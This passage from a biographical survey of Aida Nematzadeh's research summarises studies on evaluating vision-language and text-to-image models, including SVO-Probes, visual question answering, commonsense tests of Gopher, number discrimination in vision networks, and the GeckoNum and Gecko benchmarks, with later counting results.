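Hendricks and Nematzadeh took the combinations from the captions of a common training dataset, so the words would be familiar to the models. They found photographs through Google's image search and had people check them and write the sentences. Three people then judged which photographs matched each sentence, and at least two had to agree.

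The standard model from the previous study gave these results. The average counts matching and non-matching pairs equally, so a model that always answered "match" would score 50%.

| What differs | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94.4% | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| Verb | 93.8% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Object | 94.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% |

Verbs were the hardest for all seven versions of the model. The order of difficulty was the same for combinations that were rare in the training data and those that were common, so rarity did not explain it. Subjects may have been harder than objects partly because the substituted subjects were more similar in meaning, like "child" and "adult", but similarity did not explain why verbs were hardest.

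The model mainly erred by accepting too many pairs. A version trained on MSCOCO rejected 60.9% of non-matching pairs, while the standard model rejected 34.8%, but the MSCOCO version also accepted fewer of the correct ones. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggested that the standard model had learned from loosely related web captions to treat any related sentence as a match. Dropping the hidden-region objective, which had barely affected the search for photographs, raised the overall average from 64.3% to 69.5%.

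*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) disputed how much the test revealed about verbs. It used guided masking, in which models predict a masked verb in a caption, and they got the verb right in more than 75% of captions. The two results are compatible, because a model may connect a verb with an image and still accept wrong sentences too often. The newer test may also be easier, because the other words in a caption limit which verbs make sense.

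### More data or better training objectives?

By 2023, researchers had designed several models to connect words with particular parts of an image, but nobody had compared them on tests like SVO-Probes. Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, did so with Nematzadeh and Hendricks as equal senior contributors. They compared four models:

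- **ALBEF** learns from whole images and their captions.
- **BLIP** does too, but also learns to write captions and filters out poor ones.
- **PEVL** builds on ALBEF and receives the positions of objects as numbers inserted into the caption.
- **X-VLM** also builds on ALBEF, but has to predict where an object is, and to match a phrase with one region while the rest of the image is hidden.

Besides SVO-Probes, they used VALSE, which covers skills such as counting, and VSR, which tests spatial relations such as "under". In the fourth test, Winoground, the model must match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

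| Model | Training images | SVO-Probes | VALSE | VSR | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| ALBEF | 4 million | 87.6% | 69.1% | 57.3% | 11.0% |
| ALBEF | 14 million | 88.6% | 69.4% | 58.3% | 12.7% |
| BLIP, larger version | 129 million | 50.8% | 70.3% | 50.3% | 12.2% |
| PEVL | 14 million | 86.2% | 68.9% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| X-VLM | 4 million | 88.9% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
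| X-VLM | 16 million | 90.0% | 74.5% | 64.3% | 21.2% |

Bugliarello and colleagues counted an answer on SVO-Probes as correct if the matching image scored higher than the other one. Hendricks and Nematzadeh had decided against this scoring because a model that gives the right image 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90 would pass. The high scores therefore do not mean that models had nearly mastered verbs in two years.

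Training ALBEF on 10 million more images raised its average score by 1.0 point, while X-VLM's method raised the average by 5.2 points with the original 4 million images. BLIP's results are weaker evidence against the benefit of more data, because all four tests rely on matching scores, which may not suit a model trained to write text.

X-VLM had also learned from extra data, in which people had marked and described objects. To separate the effect of this data from that of X-VLM's training objectives, the researchers rebuilt ALBEF and trained it on the data without those objectives. It scored 69.3% on VALSE and 58.2% on VSR, about the same as without the data (68.7% and 59.3%). The best version with the objectives reached 71.1% and 62.5%. More data helped only when the training objective used the marked regions, and descriptive phrases were more useful than single-word labels. Some skills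 did not improve steadily with training. Counting, which Nematzadeh later studied in image generators, improved briefly and then got worse.

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about an image. Researchers usually train and test these models on different parts of the same dataset. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) instead tested ALBEF and an older model, ViLBERT, on datasets the models had not been trained on. According to the paper's contribution statement, Nematzadeh provided "significant project support and advice", helped run experiments and contributed significantly to the writing.

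The table shows the accuracy of the version of ALBEF that writes its own answers. VQAv2 is the most widely used dataset, GQA has questions that require several steps of reasoning, and Visual Genome has questions about whole images or parts of them. VizWiz consists of photographs and spoken questions from visually impaired people.

| Trained on | Tested on VQAv2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
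|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

In every column, the model trained on the same dataset scored best. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models were largely learning the datasets rather than the general skill. For example, ViLBERT sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder wore for protection, even though the skateboarder wore no protective gear. On questions whose answer was "dog", its accuracy was 47 points lower on Visual Genome, with questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?", than on GQA, where questions tend to begin "What animal...?"

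Part of the drop came from the scoring, which compares answers word for word and can mark "on table" wrong if the expected answer is "table". When people judged ViLBERT's answers instead, its accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets shrank but did not disappear.

More data made little difference here too. Training ALBEF on 4 million captioned images before it learned to answer questions raised its accuracy by a median of 4.9 points, and increasing that to 14 million images added only 0.6. Models that wrote their own answers usually did better on unfamiliar data than those that chose from a fixed list, which often did not contain the right answer. The study did not compare training objectives as directly as the X-VLM study did.

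### Gopher, Flamingo and common sense

Aida Nematzadeh's bibliography also includes two large DeepMind projects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), by Jack Rae, Sebastian Borgeaud and many others, introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Gopher was more than 50% larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 and learned from web pages, news, books and code. Flamingo (2022) added image input to an existing language model and could take on a new task after seeing a few examples. Nematzadeh was one of its 27 authors.

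Several of her co-authors on smaller papers also worked on these projects. Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, the first author of the Flamingo paper, worked on both video papers and the study of training ingredients. Lisa Anne Hendricks and John Mellor co-wrote the Gopher paper. Jordan Hoffmann, Xiang Lorraine Li, Adhiguna Kuncoro and Cyprien de Masson d'Autume did too, and they joined Nematzadeh and Phil Blunsom in a study that tested Gopher on everyday knowledge. Blunsom also co-wrote both video papers and the study of visual question answering.

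In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) gave Gopher four multiple-choice tests without training it on them first. In one question, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the model has to choose whether Tracy is "giving", "selfish" or "very generous". The researchers scored each answer *y* to a question *x* by its average log probability:

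s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the answer's *n* tokens, which are words or parts of words. Dividing by *n* keeps longer answers from scoring lower merely because of their length. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score.

As a control, the researchers removed the question and had the model score the answers alone. If the wrong answers were as plausible as the right one, the model could do no better than chance.

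| Test | Subject | Guessing | Answers alone | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | How a short story continues | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa | People's feelings and motives | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| PIQA | How to do everyday tasks | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |

On PIQA, Gopher scored only about 7 points higher with the question than with the answers alone. Larger models were also better at guessing without the question on HellaSwag and PIQA, so part of their apparent progress did not come from reasoning about the situation. Giving Gopher up to 64 solved examples helped substantially only on Social IQa, where its score rose by about 7 points. With a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, changes to the scoring formula and the prompt wording shifted the HellaSwag result by nearly 20 points.

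Hoffmann and colleagues also compared six models, from 44 million parameters up to Gopher, and extrapolated from the trend that matching human performance would take at least 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three tests. The projection assumed that only size would change, so it is a poor guide to later models. Even at the time, an 11-billion-parameter model that had been trained on commonsense questions beat Gopher by more than 10 points on every test.

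Researchers have since looked for other ways to measure common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) measured common sense in people as well as models, and compared the models' results with their scores on a conventional benchmark.

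## DeepMind: testing image generators, and her public comments on evaluation, since 2023

In 2023 Nematzadeh examined how neural networks handle number, working with Ivana Kajić, a DeepMind colleague who had also worked on the study of visual question answering.

### Telling few from many

Many animals can tell a small number of things from a large one without counting. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) examined whether neural networks designed for vision can do the same. They used the numerical bisection task, developed by psychologists for animals and people. In one version, researchers trained pigeons to peck on the left for 1 or 2 shapes ("few") and on the right for 6 or 7 ("many"), then showed them the numbers in between. The share of "many" responses typically rises in an S-shaped curve as the number of shapes increases.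 Rats, monkeys, children and adults all produce such curves.

The networks trained on 400 images of white circles on a black background, labeled "few" (1 or 2 circles) or "many" (6 or 7). The researchers then tested them on new images with 1 to 7 circles. A network could succeed without any sense of number, because seven circles cover more of the image than one circle of the same size. Kajić and Nematzadeh therefore made six kinds of image, some of which kept the total white area or the total circumference constant.

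They compared four networks:

- **ResNet** combines neighboring pixels first and builds up to larger patterns.
- **ViT** is a transformer that divides the image into patches and has little built-in preference for combining neighboring ones.
- **Swin** is a transformer that merges neighboring patches in stages.
- **A simple network**, less than 1% of the size of the others, has no features designed for images.

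The table shows how often each network mislabeled new images with 1, 2, 6 or 7 circles. Guessing would give 50%.

| Images | ResNet | ViT | Swin | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles of varying size | 3.3% | 11.8% | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| Circles of equal size | 0.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| Constant total area | 0.9% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Constant total circumference | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
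| Constant total circumference, outlines only | 9.3% | 37.9% | 6.8% | 37.9% |

On the numbers they had not seen in training, ResNet and Swin often produced the S-shaped curve. Like people and animals, they were also worse at telling apart large numbers, such as 5 and 6, than small ones. ViT did badly, which is surprising because it scores within a few points of Swin on ordinary vision tests.

The resemblance to animals weakened when the researchers trained a network on one kind of image and tested it on another. Some networks then labeled every image "few" or every image "many". Some of those trained with constant circumference reversed the labels, and geometry suggests why. If *n* equal circles have a total circumference *C*, each has a radius of C/2πn, and their total area is

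n · π · (C/2πn)² = C²/4πn

Seven circles thus cover only a seventh of the area that one does. Kajić and Nematzadeh suspected that the network had learned to label darker images "many", which would be right throughout its training but wrong wherever more circles meant more white.

Training on five kinds of image at once helped ResNet and Swin with the sixth, except when the sixth was outlines with constant circumference. Swin's internal representations of the images often formed groups arranged in order of number, even when its answers were wrong, so it had information about number that it did not use. The comparison with animals is uneven because these networks learned from a few hundred images, while animals have a lifetime of experience. The researchers left open whether training first on many varied images would help.

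### Drawing the right number of objects

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, tested 12 of these models on a new set of 1,386 prompts called GeckoNum. Nematzadeh was one of the seven authors. They started from an idea in research on children's counting, that someone who understands "two" knows it means the same quantity in "two apples" as in "two letters". The prompts therefore varied the objects and sentences around each number, in three tasks:

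- **Exact numbers** from 1 to 10, as in "7 kangaroos" or "three cats above one manatee"
- **Approximate numbers and zero**, as in "fewer tables than pencils" or a watermelon with no seeds
- **Parts and fractions**, as in "A pizza cut into 3 slices"

Five people judged each image without seeing the prompt, so the requested number could not influence them. For exact numbers, they typed how many objects they saw, and the researchers took the most common answer as the count. For approximate numbers, they chose the best of three or five descriptions, and for parts and fractions they answered yes-or-no questions. At least three of the five gave the same answer in over 96% of cases.

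The table shows the best model from each of the five families on exact numbers.

| Model | Exact numbers | Approximate numbers and zero | Parts and fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Midjourney v6 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 48.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 40.0% | 33.9% | 47.8% |
| Muse-B (Google) | 39.8% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Imagen-C (Google) | 34.9% | 27.0% | 50.6% |
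| Chance | 10.0% | 24.6% | 50.0% |

Accuracy fell quickly as the requested number rose. DALL·E 3's dropped by 18 percentage points from one object to two, 9 more from two to three, and 23 more from three to four. All the models tended to draw too many objects. Ten of the 12 were more accurate when the prompt contained "three" than when it contained "3", and nine were more accurate with common nouns than with rare ones. Neither difference should affect a model with a general concept of number. DALL·E 3 showed neither effect, but the comparison of nouns used only about 40 words.

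Zero was the hardest quantity in the prompts about a single kind of object. Even DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a cake with no candles. The scores on parts and fractions are harder to interpret because some prompts produced only two relevant questions, one of which was whether the object was there. A picture of whole apples could therefore score 50% on a prompt about half an apple.

Kajić and colleagues concluded that the models did not form abstract representations of numbers. They suspected that more training data would not be enough and that the design of the models might have to change.

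### Gecko: how to judge whether an image matches its prompt

Gecko, a larger project, covered all kinds of prompts as well as evaluation methods. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* as a preprint and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Nematzadeh was one of the paper's 14 authors, and she and Olivia Wiles were its two contact authors.

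The researchers first assembled 2,000 prompts. They took half from existing collections, using automatic labels to balance the skills those prompts required. For the other half, they listed 12 skills and divided them into 36 narrower ones. Counting, for example, included "1 cat" and "1 cat and 3 dogs", and drawing text included nonsense words such as "fluff floop floof!" A language model wrote most of the prompts for these narrower skills, and people checked them.

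Next, they generated images with four models and collected about 108,000 human judgments using four methods. Raters gave an image an overall rating, judged the prompt word by word, answered questions about the image, or chose between two images. The choice of method changed the ranking. These are the average scores, out of 1, on the prompts from existing collections.

| Model | Overall rating | Word by word | Questions |
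|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and Imagen last by two of the methods, and their places were reversed by the third. On the prompts written for specific skills, Muse came first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last by all three methods. Some of the gaps were not statistically significant, including SDXL's lead over Muse on the existing prompts, and Wiles and colleagues judged Muse the best model overall.

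Part of the disagreement came from prompts that are hard to judge. A rater has to know what a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, looks like before deciding whether an image shows one. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which raters largely agreed, all the methods ranked the models the same way on the skill-based half. This filtering may also have removed difficult prompts that were worth testing.

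Because human judgments are slow and expensive, the project also produced an automatic score, which works in five steps:

1. A language model marks the parts of the prompt that should be visible. In "A red colored dog", it marks "red colored" and "dog".
2. It writes a question and the correct answer for each marked part, such as whether there is a dog and whether the dog is red.
3. Another model removes questions that do not follow from the prompt, since language models sometimes invent details.
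4. A vision-and-language model looks at the image and gives a score to each possible answer.
5. The program works out the correct answer's share of these scores and averages the shares over all the questions.

For *N* questions, the last step is

score = (1/N) Σ (s_correct / Σ s)

where s_correct is the score of the correct answer and the inner sum covers all the possible answers. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" for the dog, and 0.6 and 0.4 for its color (these numbers are invented). The image gets (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. Earlier methods counted only whether the top answer was correct, so this image would have scored a perfect 1 despite the doubt about the color.

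Wiles and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's overall ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score ranked the images in the same order as people did. TIFA and DSG are earlier methods based on questions, while CLIP and VQAScore give one score for the whole prompt. Gemini Flash, a newer Google model, replaced the models that wrote and answered the questions.

| Automatic score | Existing prompts | Skill-based prompts |
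|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DSG | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Gecko | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| VQAScore with Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gecko with Gemini Flash | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Removing invented questions helped the most of the three changes to TIFA. Gecko's lead over VQAScore is small, and the two were about equally good at predicting which of two images people would prefer (Gecko scored 72% and 79% on the two sets of prompts, and VQAScore scored 73% and 77%). Gecko's practical advantage is that its questions show which part of a prompt the image doesn't match.

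Even with the best correlation, scores often differ from people's judgments of individual images. Gecko was more reliable for comparing whole models. It found every significant difference among the four, but four models give only six pairs. Kajić and colleagues found that, on simple GeckoNum prompts, Gecko scored correct images higher than incorrect ones for all five generators they examined, but it put only 7 of the 10 pairs of generators in the right order.

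### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Google used the simplest GeckoNum prompts to test its next image generator. In the company's report, *Imagen 3* (2024), the new model was 12 percentage points more accurate than DALL·E 3, though generating exact numbers of objects remained difficult.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, tested whether more data and larger models would solve the problem. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The researchers further trained three of these models, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 artificial images of 1 to 50 objects. The models still drew the exact number less than 23% of the time, and using more than 5,000 images did not help.

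The starting noise strongly influenced how many objects appeared, regardless of the number requested. When the researchers built a layout with the right number of positions into the noise, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%. This supports the suspicion of Kajić and colleagues that data alone would not be enough. But the further training was short, so a model trained from the start on many accurately labeled images might still learn to count.

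Large numbers remained difficult for image generators in 2026. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) requested between 1 and 100 objects and rated each image by how close its count was to the number requested, so a count 10% off would score about 0.9. None of five commercial systems reached 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects when the prompt named one kind of object, and none exceeded 0.16 for 76 to 100. Human counters often disagreed about the most crowded images, so the scores above 50 objects are less certain. The OpenAI images came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, so their scores don't show how well the company's 2026 models, such as GPT-Image-2.5, would perform.

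Wadhwa and colleagues proposed that objects merge when a model places two of them in the same spot. If a model places *n* objects at random in *M* positions, the expected number lost is roughly n(n − 1)/2M. With 100 positions, about 0.4 of an object would disappear from a group of 10 and about 1.8 from a group of 20. Prompts for a grid scored higher than those for a scene or a random arrangement, as this explanation predicts. The explanation cannot account for the extra objects that Kajić and colleagues often found.

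Grids also helped Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), people counted exactly the requested number of objects in 21% of its images when the prompt asked for 12 to 30. The share was 37% when the objects formed a complete grid and 13% otherwise, although only 17 images in total had the right number.

Counting the items in an image is a different skill, and some models are now very good at it. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly counted every test image with fewer than 60 dots. Most of the other models made many mistakes. Models tested on both dots and photographs did worse on photographs; GPT-5 mini scored 48% on dots and 12% on photographs.

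Such mistakes matter when researchers use models to grade image generators. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), 2,280 generated images scored 79.3% on counting when people judged them, and 83.5% or 85.0%, depending on the instructions, when a small open model, Gemma3n-E4B, did. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, an object detector erred in the other direction, missing an average of 2.5 objects per Qwen-Image picture.

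General tests of how well images follow prompts have also had to change. *EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, as substantially saturated, meaning that many models now score too high for it to tell them apart. Its automatic grader can also misjudge newer images. It rejected one picture of three apples because it counted only two, but GPT-5.5 accepted the picture. The replacement, GenEval2, has 800 prompts at eight levels of complexity, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026).

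### Present post and public statements

Jay Shah, a machine learning engineer at the medical AI company PathAI, interviewed Nematzadeh for *Beyond Accuracy*, an episode of The Jay Shah Podcast published on October 23, 2025. The episode lists her as a senior staff research scientist. According to its description, she analyzes what models learn in order to find their failures and guide improvements.

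Much of the interview covers subjects from her research, including how to evaluate models, whether language models understand numbers, and whether they learn theory of mind. It also covers how much data matters relative to model design, the use of language models as judges, the pressure to publish in AI, and whether to do a doctorate in the field. The description lists these subjects without her answers, and no transcript appears to be available.

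The bibliography *Aida Nematzadeh* lists at least 48 papers from 2011 to 2025, the latest being the conference version of Gecko. A limited search found no papers by her from 2026, no change of job, no other talks, and no public statements on AI safety, risk or governance.
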